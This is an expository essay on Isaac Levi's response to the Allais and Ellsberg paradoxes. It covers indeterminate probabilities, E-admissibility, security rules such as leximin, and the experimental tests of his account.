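# Isaac Levi on the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes: indeterminate probability and the independence axiom

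## What do the Allais and Ellsberg choices seem to show?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results of the options are uncertain. Its standard account is expected utility theory. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many thoughtful people depart from that theory, and in 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg published another. These are known as the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, and on the usual reading both count against the theory's independence axiom.

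In *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi held instead that we can keep the independence axiom and should give up the assumption that a rational agent must be able to rank all the options. Whether this is the better diagnosis depends on exactly how the choices conflict with the theory.

### Expected utility and two of its axioms

Expected utility theory assigns each possible result a utility, a number that measures how much the agent values it, and assigns each event a probability. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a bet on a fair coin that yields a result with utility 10 on heads and 2 on tails has an expected utility of 6. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The zero and unit of a utility scale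 are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale, so one can choose the utilities of two results, provided the preferred one gets the higher number, and measure the rest against them.

Ellsberg called this doctrine the "Bernoulli proposition", after Daniel Bernoulli, who in the eighteenth century separated the utility of money from its amount. Taken by itself it asks a great deal, since few people carry exact utilities and probabilities in their heads. Its defenders therefore argue for it indirectly, from axioms about preference. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did this for lotteries with known probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), extended the result to acts whose consequences depend on events with no given probabilities. Anyone whose preferences obey Savage's postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility. The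 postulates look much more compelling than the Bernoulli proposition does, as Ellsberg (2001), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, conceded, and a critic has to say which of them to reject. (The book is Ellsberg's doctoral thesis of 1962, with an introduction by Levi.)

Ordering, Savage's postulate P1, requires preferences over options to be complete and transitive. A person choosing among three flats satisfies it if she can rank them from best to worst, allowing ties. She violates it if she finds the quiet flat neither better nor worse than the central one, and not equally good either.

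Under the independence axiom, a part that two options share must not affect which of them is preferred. Suppose two friends are deciding between a walk on the coast and a walk in the hills. If it rains, they will stay at home and watch a film, whichever walk they had planned. Replacing the film with a board game changes both plans in the same way, so it should not turn a preference for the coast into a preference for the hills. For acts with uncertain results, the axiom is Savage's P2, the sure-thing principle. More generally, suppose one option yields *a* and another yields *b* if some event happens, and both yield *c* if it does not. Changing *c* to *d* in both must not change the preference between them.

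A narrower version covers only lotteries with known probabilities. Under it, an agent who prefers one lottery to another should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, provided that the remaining chance brings the same thing in both cases. Mongin (2018) points out in *The Allais Paradox* that the early disputants often treated the two versions as one, although they are not mathematically equivalent. The difference matters for Ellsberg, who wanted to keep the narrow version and reject the broad one.

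### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and four bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The chooser decides between bets I and II, and separately between bets III and IV. People commonly choose I over II and IV over III. Bet I has a known one-in-three chance of winning and bet IV a known two-in-three chance, while the chances of winning II and III depend on the unknown mixture.

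If the utility of $0 is 0 and the utility of $100 is 1, the expected utility of each bet is its probability of paying. Red has probability 1/3, so if black has probability *p*, yellow has probability 2/3 − *p*.

- Bet I has expected utility 1/3 and bet II has *p*. Bet I comes out ahead only if *p* is below 1/3.
- Bet III has 1/3 + (2/3 − *p*), or 1 − *p*, and bet IV has 2/3. Bet IV comes out ahead only if *p* is above 1/3.

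No single value of *p* fits both choices. An unusual attitude to money can't explain them either, because there are just two prizes and the calculation assumes only that $100 is better than $0. The opposite choices, II over I and III over IV, lead to the same contradiction.

The table shows the conflict with independence. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. Apart from the yellow column, I is identical to III and II is identical to IV, so anyone who obeys the axiom and prefers I to II must prefer III to IV.

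Ellsberg had a simpler example of the same preference, with two urns of red and black balls. One urn is half red and half black, and the ratio in the other is unknown. Many people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they would rather bet on the fifty-fifty urn whichever colour wins. If their bets revealed probabilities, red and black in the unknown urn would each have a probability below one half, although the two must sum to one.

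### Allais's prizes

Allais stated his gambles only as probabilities of winning 100 million or 500 million francs. Levi's version uses a draw from an urn of 100 balls, with prizes in dollars.

| Option | Red (10 balls) | White (1 ball) | Blue (89 balls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $2,500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $2,500,000 | $0 | $0 |

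Here people commonly choose option 1 over 2 and option 4 over 3. Option 1 makes the chooser rich for certain, and even a one in a hundred chance of getting nothing seems too great a risk to take for the larger prize in option 2. Neither option 3 nor option 4 guarantees a prize. Their chances of winning, 11 and 10 in a hundred, feel nearly the same, so people choose the one with the larger prize.

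Set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $2,500,000 at 1, and let *u* be the utility of $500,000.

- Option 1 has expected utility *u*, and option 2 has 0.10 + 0.89*u*. Option 1 comes out ahead only if 0.11*u* exceeds 0.10, which means that *u* is above 10/11.
- Option 3 has 0.11*u* and option 4 has 0.10. Option 4 comes out ahead only if *u* is below 10/11.

No single utility function can fit both choices, because they require it to fall on opposite sides of the same threshold. The threshold is the same because, as the table shows, the two pairs differ only in the blue column, where both options in each pair have the same payoff.

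A value of *u* above 10/11 means that the first $500,000 is worth more than ten times as much to the agent as the further $2,000,000, which is a possible but strong attitude. Ellsberg, who credits the point to Andrew Marshall, observed that a person who really preferred option 3 to option 4 would be giving up average winnings of $250,000 for average winnings of $55,000, with almost the same chance of ending up with nothing. Ellsberg thought it obvious to prefer option 4 to option 3, and in most moods he leaned towards option 2 as well. Expected utility theory allows this combination.

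This pattern is common, but many people do not choose that way. In the five main experiments from 1968 to 1979 that Mongin reviews, between 27 and 61 per cent of subjects violated the theory in problems of Allais's type, and most of the figures were 42 per cent or lower.

### Mistakes or counterexamples?

Figures like these refute the theory as a description of behaviour, but its leading defenders had already stopped defending it as an accurate description. At a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, the economist Paul Samuelson gave up the claim that it was empirically valid entirely, and Savage claimed only that real behaviour sometimes agreed with it. Mongin shows from the proceedings that the dispute was over whether a rational person should obey the theory. Allais intended the paradox to apply to the "rational man", and Levi's theory is also about how an agent ought to choose.

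Savage argued that the common choices in Allais's problem are mistakes. He had made them himself when he first saw the problem, preferring option 1 to option 2 and option 4 to option 3, and he admitted that he still felt drawn to both. He then pictured the gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets. In both problems, his choice makes no difference on 89 of the tickets, so he set those aside. On the other eleven, both problems offer the same choice between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Savage preferred the certain $500,000. He concluded that he should take option 3 over option 4, and that in reversing his first preference he had "corrected an error".

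Ellsberg found this unconvincing. Savage had asked himself what he preferred only in the reduced problem, where one option is certain. He never went back to ask which of options 3 and 4 he preferred, where neither is certain, but inferred the answer from the sure-thing principle. A person who reasons this way cannot discover that he disagrees with the principle. The objection has force because Savage himself held that anyone who keeps preferences that conflict with the principle after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify it. The objection does not show that the principle is false, though. Someone who did go back to compare options 3 and 4, and then came to see the appeal of option 4 as an illusion, would have reached Savage's conclusion legitimately.

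Allais denied that there was any error to correct. In his view, rationality requires ordering the options, using objective probabilities where they exist, and preferring one lottery to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level and a better chance of reaching some. These requirements neither include nor imply independence. A prudent person may care a great deal about removing the last small risk of getting nothing, and much less about an equal reduction in a risk that stays large. Allais also argued that one cannot value the parts of a gamble separately, because what one ticket in a ten-ticket lottery is worth to someone depends on whether he already holds the other nine. By the time Levi wrote, others had also challenged independence, including the economist Mark Machina in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (1982) and the philosopher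 Edward McClennen in *Sure-Thing Doubts* (1983).

Ellsberg's objection to the axiom was narrower and concerned what he called ambiguity, where the agent's information is too scanty, vague or contradictory to single out one assignment of probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described the common choices in such cases as "deliberate and orderly". Many people don't expect the worst but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate.

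He turned this into a rule. The agent calculates an option's expected utility using her best-guess probabilities, and its lowest expected utility under any probabilities she has not excluded. She then takes a weighted average of the two, giving the first a weight *r*, between 0 and 1, that reflects her confidence in her best guess.

In the urn, *p* may lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and a natural best guess is 1/3. The expected utilities of bets I and IV don't depend on *p*, so these bets score 1/3 and 2/3. Bet II has a best-guess value of 1/3 and a lowest value of 0, so it scores *r*/3. Bet III has a best-guess value of 2/3 and a lowest value of 1/3, so it scores (1 + *r*)/3. Whenever *r* is less than 1, bet I beats II and bet IV beats III, as in the common choices. In his thesis, Ellsberg extended the rule to include the highest expected utility, so that it could also fit people who favour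 the ambiguous bets. Both versions give every option a score, so they preserve ordering and give up independence.

### Why ambiguity does not explain the Allais choices

In Allais's urn the chooser knows the number of balls of each colour. Only one assignment of probabilities is reasonable, so an option's best-guess value and its lowest value both equal its ordinary expected utility. Ellsberg's rule therefore recommends the same choices as Savage's theory, and no value of *r* or *u* makes it recommend both 1 over 2 and 4 over 3. The Allais choices also violate the narrow version of independence, for known probabilities, which Ellsberg had hoped to keep out of the dispute.

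Ellsberg wrote that before studying Allais's examples, he would have expected to accept Savage's postulates wherever the probabilities were definite, as with an urn of known composition, but "Now I am not so sure." He offered an analogy rather than a solution: "Certainty is to Risk, as Risk is to Ambiguity". In both problems, changing the payoff that two options share can turn one of them into a different kind of option. Raising the blue payoff from nothing to $500,000 turns option 3, a gamble, into option 1, a sure thing. Raising the yellow payoff from nothing to $100 turns bet II, whose chances are unknown, into bet IV, whose chances are known.

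The likeness is real, but in his introduction to Ellsberg's thesis Levi objects that it does not provide a rule of choice. It leaves open how much of expected utility theory Ellsberg would have to give up where probabilities are known. A single treatment of both paradoxes would have to rest on a shared feature other than ambiguous probability.

Levi questioned the axiom that Savage, Allais and Ellsberg had all kept, which requires a rational agent to have a complete ranking of her options. Following the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey, he held that an inquirer should suspend judgment on disputed points until inquiry settles them. If the probability of black is unsettled in Ellsberg's problem, and the utility of $500,000 is unsettled in Allais's, the agent may not have a ranking of the options by expected utility, in which case her choices can't reveal one.

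## How does Levi make the choices rational and keep independence?

Levi extended the duty to suspend judgment from factual claims to probabilities and values. Someone facing Ellsberg's urn has no evidence about the ratio of black balls to yellow, yet two schools would have her settle on a probability for black. One lets her adopt any number consistent with her other probabilities, which Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, likened to picking judgments "out of one's hat". The other, following Harold Jeffreys and Rudolf Carnap, looks for objective principles for deriving the number from the evidence. Levi thought these attempts typically ended in inconsistency or obscurity. He sided with the statisticians Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Abraham Wald, who held that a person without grounds for a definite probability should not assign one.

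Levi argued that the need to bet now forces an agent to pick a bet but cannot justify a conclusion about what the urn contains, because it gives her no new information about the urn. Here he disagreed with Peirce, who seems to have accepted that practical life does not let us wait and suspend judgment as science does. Levi applied his argument to values too, using Sartre's example of a son torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He held that the son can join without believing that this is best all things considered, and that his values may remain as divided as before.

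### Indeterminate and imprecise probabilities

A person who puts the chance that a friend will be late at between 60 and 70 per cent may have a single degree of belief, say 64 per cent, that she cannot identify exactly, in which case her probability is imprecise. If she has instead weighed everything she knows and found no reason to settle on any one number in that range, her probability is indeterminate, and introspection would not reveal a single figure.

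In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), Levi complained that defenders of expected utility theory, whom he called strict Bayesians, kept mistaking indeterminacy for imprecision. Strict Bayesians hold that a rational agent is committed to one probability function and one utility function, whether or not she can say what they are. Levi granted that poor memory, stress and limited powers of calculation are no objection to this ideal, because they make any ideal hard to meet. But he claimed that even superhuman reasoners should sometimes have no single probability function.

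He therefore represented an agent's probability judgments by a credal state, the set of probability functions that she has not ruled out for computing expected utilities. He called these functions permissible. In Ellsberg's urn, they give red a probability of 1/3 and black any probability *p* from 0 to 2/3. The urn can hold only 61 mixtures, but Levi also counted every weighted average of permissible functions as permissible, so the range has no gaps. He also represented the agent's utilities by a set of permissible functions.

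A strict Bayesian who is unsure of her own probability for black should still choose as if she had one, and should use the same one in both of Ellsberg's problems. If she takes bet I over bet II, she must take III over IV. An agent whose probability is indeterminate has no single probability to use in both problems. She may take bet I, which is best if *p* is 0.2, and also bet IV, which is best if *p* is 0.5, because she has ruled out neither value.

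### The two steps

In the first step of Levi's procedure, the agent computes the expected utility of every available option under each pairing of a permissible probability function with a permissible utility function. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility, or ties for the highest, under at least one pairing. Levi required a rational agent to choose an E-admissible option. If she has only one permissible pairing, this is the usual rule of maximising expected utility.

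When several options are E-admissible, the agent may compare their security levels, meaning how badly each could turn out, and keep only the most secure, which are called S-admissible. Levi required this step in his 1974 paper on indeterminate probabilities, but in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) he made it optional and allowed other secondary criteria in its place. He also let the agent decide what counts as security, which can be an option's worst payoff or its lowest expected utility under any permissible function.

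Levi's rule considers expected utility before security, so a concern for security cannot lead to unlimited caution. Suppose that in Allais's first problem the chance of the largest prize stayed at one in ten, but the chance of getting nothing from option 2 fell from one in a hundred to one in a million. Someone who looked only at worst payoffs would still choose option 1. Under Levi's rule, she could choose it only if she had not ruled out that the first $500,000 was worth at least 100,000 times as much to her as the further $2,000,000. Otherwise, option 1 would not be E-admissible, and its security would be irrelevant.

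### The solution for Ellsberg's urn

Since the credal state includes values of *p* both below and above 1/3, all four bets are E-admissible. At this stage the agent may choose either bet in each pair. The security levels are as follows.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest expected utility | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/3 | 1/3 | $0 |
| II | *p* | 0 | $0 |
| III | 1 − *p* | 1/3 | $0 |
| IV | 2/3 | 2/3 | $0 |

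An agent who measures security by lowest expected utility chooses bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III, which is the common pattern. Comparing the worst or second-worst payoffs cannot explain this pattern, because every bet's worst payoff is nothing and its second-worst is $100.

This reasoning applies to someone who faces the two problems separately. Levi observed that if she had to settle both at once, all four combinations of choices would be E-admissible, and two would tie for best on security: I with IV, and II with III. If one draw decides both bets, each of these two combinations pays exactly $100 whatever the colour of the ball.

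### The solution for Allais's prizes

In Allais's problem the probabilities are known, so Levi placed the indeterminacy in the utility of money. *Conflict and Social Agency* gives his solution for a version with prizes of $1 million and $5 million. The chooser, whom Levi named Mr Unsurething, prefers more money to less. He is sure that the first million means more to him than the next four, but has not decided whether it means more than ten times as much. Levi thought it absurd that Mr Unsurething should have to answer that question to count as rational.

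With the prizes used earlier, suppose Unsurething values the first $500,000 at 4 to 19 times the further $2,000,000. On the earlier scale, the utility *u* of $500,000 then runs from 0.8 to 0.95. This range spans the 10/11 threshold, so both options in each pair are E-admissible.

Unsurething now turns to the payoffs. Option 1 guarantees $500,000 while option 2 may pay nothing, so he takes option 1. Options 3 and 4 may each pay nothing, so he compares their second-worst payoffs, which are $500,000 and $2,500,000, and takes option 4. This rule, called leximin, compares options from the worst payoff upwards until they differ.

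The result depends on comparing the options' possible prizes rather than their payoffs on each colour. Option 4 pays nothing on white and on blue, whereas option 3 pays nothing only on blue. If Unsurething listed each option's payoffs for the three colours from lowest to highest, the second entry would be $500,000 for option 3 and $0 for option 4, and leximin would select option 3. Levi's solution therefore needs a notion of security that does not depend on how likely the worst prize is. Some may find that odd, because the one advantage of option 3 is its slightly smaller chance of paying nothing.

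Lowest expected utility does not produce the Allais choices, although using it here as well as in Ellsberg's problem would be neater. When utilities vary, an option's lowest expected utility depends on which two prizes fix the scale. The table shows the results for Unsurething under each of the three possible pairs.

| Prizes set at 0 and 1 | Lowest for options 1 and 2 | Lowest for options 3 and 4 | Selected |
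|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $2,500,000 | 0.800 and 0.812 | 0.088 and 0.100 | 2 and 4 |
| $0 and $500,000 | 1.000 and 0.995 | 0.110 and 0.105 | 1 and 3 |
| $500,000 and $2,500,000 | 0.00 and −0.09 | −16.91 and −17.00 | 1 and 3 |

No other range that includes values on both sides of 10/11 would do better. On any one of these scales, a single utility function at one end of the range gives all four options their lowest values. Choosing by lowest expected utility then amounts to maximising expected utility with that function, and no single function favours both option 1 and option 4. The rule is also defective because the choices it selects change with a scale that is supposed to be arbitrary.

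Levi's solutions to the two paradoxes therefore share the first step but not the second. An agent who always measured security by lowest expected utility would have a reason for the Ellsberg choices but not the Allais choices, while one who always used leximin would have a reason for the Allais choices but not the Ellsberg choices. An agent could have a reason for both by applying leximin to the prizes first and using lowest expected utility to break ties. Levi's theory allows this compound rule but does not favor it over the alternatives.

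In his introduction to Ellsberg's thesis, Levi wrote that indeterminacy offers a "unitary way" of treating both problems. His account of why the choices are permissible is unitary, but his account of why people make them is less so, because agents can pick their own secondary criterion and almost any pattern of choices can then be explained after the fact. For example, someone who compared the highest permissible expected utilities would take bets II and III, and she would also be rational under Levi's theory.

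### Choosing without preferring

Levi must still show that these choices are compatible with independence. Economists often define preference by choice: a person weakly prefers one option to another if she is prepared to choose it when offered only those two. Levi concedes in his introduction that, on this definition, someone who takes only bet I from the first pair and only bet IV from the second violates the axiom. But the definition makes preferences complete for anyone who is always prepared to choose something, so it does not allow for suspended judgment.

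Levi applied the independence axiom to preference by expected utility. An agent strictly prefers one option to another in this sense only if it has the higher expected utility on every permissible function. If the two are equal on every function, she is indifferent between them. If one option has the higher expected utility on some functions and the other has it on others, she cannot compare them. Bets I and II are not comparable in this sense, and neither are bets III and IV, so the ordering axiom fails. When she takes bet I for its security, she chooses it without preferring it to bet II, so independence does not require her to prefer bet III to bet IV.

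Independence still constrains her. Bet I exceeds bet II in expected utility by 1/3 − *p*, and bet III exceeds bet IV by (1 − *p*) − 2/3, which is the same amount. Every permissible function therefore ranks I above II exactly when it ranks III above IV. If she learns that at most 20 of the balls are black, then *p* is at most 2/9, she prefers both I and III, and it would be irrational to choose IV. In Allais's problem, the difference in expected utility is 0.11*u* − 0.10 for both pairs. If every permissible value of *u* is above 10/11, the chooser must take options 1 and 3, as Savage did on reflection. If every permissible value is below 10/11, the chooser must take 2 and 4.

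Levi understood preference in this way because strict Bayesians themselves want preference to agree with expected utility. Ellsberg had also written that an ambiguous option has a set of expected utilities "among which [the decision-maker] cannot discriminate". Levi thought it a very short step from there to concluding that the decision-maker cannot rank the options. Ellsberg did not take that step because he interpreted a reversal of choice as a reversal of preference.

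A critic may object that Levi has saved the axiom by changing what it applies to. Savage's programme relied on evidence from choices, and in a choice between two bets, Levi's agent may behave exactly like someone who prefers I to II and IV to III. Levi argued that the distinction between choosing a bet and preferring it makes a practical difference when there are three or more options.

### Is the security step a further departure?

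The philosopher Katie Steele agrees with Levi that beliefs may be indeterminate and that this can make the Ellsberg choices permissible. But indeterminacy does not explain why someone would firmly favor bet I when bet II is also permissible, so Levi needs the security step. Steele finds a rule of this kind very plausible, but she argues that it breaks with expected utility theory more seriously than a failure of ordering does. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, she describes Levi's theory as relaxing "at least ordering".

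A variation on the urn shows how much the security step can add. If the prize on bet II rises from $100 to $1,000,000 and bet I stays the same, bet I is still E-admissible, because it is best if there are no black balls, and the lowest expected utility of bet II is still 0. An agent who measures security by lowest expected utility will therefore still choose bet I. Giving up ordering alone would leave her free to take either bet. Under Ellsberg's rule, a valuable enough prize would lead her to choose bet II whenever she had any confidence in her best guess.

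The best reply on Levi's behalf is that security matters only when the agent's probabilities and utilities don't settle the choice. Expected utility theory likewise doesn't settle the choice between two options with equal expected utility, and nobody thinks that a person violates the theory by breaking the tie on other grounds. Levi insisted that an appeal to security reflects a secondary part of what the agent values, not a pessimistic judgment about the probabilities. The agent can also avoid the odd result with the million dollars by skipping the security step, or she may have grounds to rule out very low values of *p*. If she has ruled out every value below 1/100, and the million is worth at least 34 times as much to her as $100, bet II is the only E-admissible option.

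Rush Stewart's *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* offers a framework that supports this reply. Stewart treats admissibility as more basic than preference. An option is admissible if the agent's beliefs and values do not rule it out, and these commitments only sometimes amount to a ranking. Further criteria can then narrow down the admissible options. Stewart draws on Jeff Helzner, who formalized such two-stage choices by making judgments of admissibility conditional on the agent's commitments. In this framework, a second criterion supplements the agent's beliefs and values without contradicting them.

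The comparison with a tie is inexact. If two options are equally good, adding a dollar to the prize of one makes it better. But if a dollar is added to the prize on bet II, the two bets remain incomparable, and an agent who looks to security still chooses bet I. Steele is therefore right that the security step is a separate departure from expected utility theory, although it creates no preference that would violate independence. Levi can avoid this departure by omitting the step, but then his theory permits the common choices without explaining why they are common.

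## Do people choose in the way Levi's account says?

Levi proposed his theory as a standard of rational choice, so people's failure to meet it would not refute it. But he also claimed that the theory could account for the answers subjects give in experiments. In his introduction to Ellsberg's thesis, he wrote that "considerable experimental research" had confirmed that choices like those in Ellsberg's urn are deliberate, and that people often stand by them after careful review. This is evidence that the choices are not careless, but it does not favour Levi's explanation over Ellsberg's. To do that, experiments would have to show that people stay within the E-admissible options and then choose among them by security.

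### Maher's objection and Levi's changes

The philosopher Patrick Maher disputed the descriptive claim with counterexamples in *Levi on the Allais and Ellsberg Paradoxes* (1989). Levi replied in the same volume of the journal and loosened the security step, so that agents may ignore small differences in payoff and may prefer an option because its worst result is less probable.

Leximin needed loosening because a tiny difference in worst payoffs can decide the choice. Suppose option 3 in Allais's problem paid $1 on blue instead of nothing. Its worst payoff would then be $1 higher than option 4's, so leximin would select it. Hardly anyone who liked option 4 would give it up for that difference, and Levi's first change does not require them to.

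The second change deals with a different weakness, which is that leximin ignores how probable the worst result is. Mr Unsurething values $500,000 at between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where nothing is 0 and $2,500,000 is 1. Suppose he is offered either a 99 per cent chance of $500,000 or an 85 per cent chance of $2,500,000. The first gamble has an expected utility of between 0.79 and 0.94 and the second has 0.85, so both are E-admissible. Both may pay nothing, and the second-worst payoff is larger in the second gamble, so leximin selects that one. Yet in Allais's first problem he took a certain $500,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing, so it would be strange if he now accepted a 15 per cent chance. If he may consider the probability of the worst result, he can take the first gamble.

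The second change works against Levi in the original problem. The chance of getting nothing is 0.89 with option 3 and 0.90 with option 4, so an agent who prefers the less probable worst result will take option 3, but the common choice is option 4. Levi could extend the first change from payoffs to probabilities and let her ignore a difference of 0.01. She would then compare the second-worst payoffs and take option 4, as before. But the chance of getting nothing with option 2 is also only 0.01, and it has to determine her choice between options 1 and 2. She can consistently treat the two cases differently if she compares worst payoffs before their probabilities, because the worst payoff of option 1 is $500,000. This also comes close to restating Allais's observation that people care more about removing the last small risk than about reducing a large one.

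Economists have made a similar repair. According to *Security and Potential Level Preferences with Thresholds*, models in which people attend to an option's security level fit the classic Allais choices, but experiments suggest that people systematically violate them when a bad result has a low probability. The paper adds thresholds to how people perceive security and builds them into the model's axioms. An experimenter could in principle estimate these thresholds from some of a person's choices and use them to predict others. Levi's changes, by contrast, are permissions, and they don't determine when an agent will use them.

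This makes the account very hard to test on Allais's problem. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, 17 of 29 subjects made the common pair of choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017). Levi's theory would have been just as consistent with all 29 or none making them, because it lets an undecided person choose either option in each problem. Weighted utility theory, which economists developed to accommodate Allais's choices, is easier to test. It implies that a person who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and a random mixture of the two, and the encyclopedia reports substantial evidence against this.

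An experimenter can expose Levi's account to the same kind of refutation by fixing more of it in advance. She could require a single security criterion to explain each subject's choices across several problems, or include an option that is not E-admissible and see whether people avoid it. Maher and the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima returned to the empirical question in *On the Descriptive Adequacy of Levi's Decision Theory* (1991), and Levi published a second reply that year. Later authors tried both kinds of test.

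### Preference reversal

In a preference reversal, a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet she turned down. Psychologists usually produce reversals by offering a choice between a good chance of a modest prize and a smaller chance of a larger one. People who reverse mostly choose the bet they are more likely to win but put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize.

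Levi could explain reversals without attributing inconsistent preferences to people, because choosing between two bets and choosing between a bet and a sum of money are different decision problems. In his example, the first bet gives a 90 per cent chance of $1 million and the second an 80 per cent chance of $5 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, that of $5 million is 1 and that of $1 million is *v*, the first bet has an expected utility of 0.9*v* and the second has 0.8, so the first is better only if *v* is above 8/9. If the agent's permissible values of *v* run from 0.80 to 0.95, both bets are E-admissible. Both may pay nothing, so leximin selects the second bet for its larger prize.

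Now suppose she has to name the smallest sum she would accept in place of each bet. A sure sum is more secure than a bet that may pay nothing, so she will accept it as soon as it is E-admissible. That happens when one permissible utility function ranks it as high as the bet, and the most cautious function is the first to do so. If that function sets *v* at 0.95, the first bet has an expected utility of 0.855 and the second 0.80, so she needs a larger sum to match the first. The agent therefore prices the first bet higher, even though she chooses the second.

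This is a genuine reversal, but of the rarer kind. Leximin cannot easily produce the common kind with bets like these, because when both bets may pay nothing, it always favours the one with the larger prize. It can produce the common kind when the bets also carry losses and the bet with the likelier prize has the smaller loss.

In *Levi's Account of Preference Reversals* (2002), the philosopher Erik Angner used possible losses to test Levi's explanation. If a person who reverses has no ranking of the two bets by expected utility, then on Levi's account she must have chosen on the basis of security, and she should have chosen the bet with the smaller possible loss. Nearly all reversals should show this pattern. Angner argued that the evidence seems to disconfirm Levi's explanation.

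Angner added that people may use different tie-breakers. Some may look at the size of the worst loss and others at its probability, so a group containing both need not choose the smaller loss nearly every time. With this reply, Angner can keep the idea that people who reverse have no settled ranking, but must give up the particular explanation of what they do next. Angner also accepted that the evidence does not affect the norm.

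### Indecision or dislike of unknown chances?

Angner's test concerns choices with indeterminate utilities, which an experimenter cannot observe. Unknown probabilities are easier to work with because the experimenter can control what subjects know about the urn.

The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky doubted that an unknown probability affects people's choices by itself. In their view, people judge an unfamiliar bet much as a good Bayesian would until they compare it with a more familiar one and become aware of their ignorance. They asked 141 Stanford students how much they would pay for a ticket worth $100 if a chip of a given colour came out of a bag. Students who priced only one ticket offered an average of $17.94 for a bag with equal numbers of each colour and $18.42 for a bag of unknown composition. Students who priced both offered an average of $24.34 for the first bag and $14.85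 for the second.

The philosophers Horacio Arló-Costa and Jeffrey Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, got a very different result with 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student first priced a single ticket that paid $55 if they drew a black chip. The two groups who drew from the even bag offered $15.33 and $13.65 on average, and the two who drew from the unknown bag offered $5.42 and $6.40. Arló-Costa and Helzner assigned whole classes to the groups, not individual students, so some of the gap may reflect differences between classes. But the gap is large, and it appeared even though the students had no second bet for comparison.

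This supports the view that unknown probabilities matter in their own right, but it doesn't favour Levi's rule. Someone who thought every proportion of black chips possible and looked only at the lowest expected utility would pay nothing for a ticket on the unknown bag. The students either excluded the worst proportions or weighed security against their best guess, as in Ellsberg's rule. Arló-Costa and Helzner thought that Ellsberg's analysis fitted the answers.

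Arló-Costa and Helzner's next experiments tested Levi's procedure directly. In the main study of *On the Explanatory Power of Indeterminate Probabilities* (2007), they told 56 students that the chance of drawing a black ball from an urn was between 40 and 60 per cent. The students then had to name every option they would be willing to choose.

| Option | Black | White | Expected payoff at 40% black | Expected payoff at 60% black |
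|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$10 | $12 | $3.20 | −$1.20 |
| B | $11 | −$9 | −$1.00 | $3.00 |
| C | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If utility is proportional to money, option C is never best, because either A or B has an expected payoff of at least $1 whatever the chance of black. Only A and B are E-admissible, and an agent who then compares their lowest expected utilities will take B. Option C is chosen under gamma-maximin, the rule that picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, whether or not that option is E-admissible. The two researchers also gave the problem to a second group of 27 students.

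| Options named | Rule that selects them | First group (56) | Second group (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | E-admissibility alone | 12 | 7 |
| B only | E-admissibility, then security | 9 | 3 |
| C only | Gamma-maximin | 22 | 12 |
| Any other answer | None of these | 13 | 5 |

In both groups, the most common answer was the one option that Levi's first step excludes. His full procedure accounts for only 12 of the 83 students. The 19 who named both A and B do not clearly support the first step either. A strict Bayesian who thinks black and white equally likely would also name both, because each would have an expected payoff of $1.

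But the result depends on the assumption about money. A referee suggested that students chose C because they disliked losses, and a fairly mild dislike would be enough. If a lost dollar counts for a quarter more than a gained one, then at an even chance of black, A has an expected utility of −0.25 and B has one of −0.125. Option C is then E-admissible, and Levi's two steps select it. The referee proposed adding $15 to every payoff, which would remove the losses and leave the differences between the options unchanged.

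Arló-Costa and Helzner had some evidence about how the students reasoned. After answering, the second group read three short arguments, one for each rule, and rated from 1 to 10 how closely each resembled their own thinking. Of the 15 students who had named only B or only C, 11 rated the matching argument 8 or higher. These students may have recognised their own reasoning or found a good justification for a choice they had already made. Either way, most of them had chosen C, and the argument for C leaves out Levi's first step.

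Another experiment in the same paper raises doubt about whether people treat unknown probabilities as indeterminate at all. Fifty-six students considered a gamble in which a coin toss decides whether a ball is drawn from an urn with equal numbers of black and white balls or from an urn of unknown composition. They said what they would need to know about a third urn to bet on it instead. For someone who leaves every proportion open in the unknown urn, the gamble is like drawing from an urn of 100 balls with at least 25 black and at least 25 white, whereas someone who treats the unknown urn as even would see it as like an urn with 50 of each. Few answers matched either figure exactly, but 34 students gave two numbers that were both nearer to 50 than to 25, and only two students gave numbers that were both nearer to 25.

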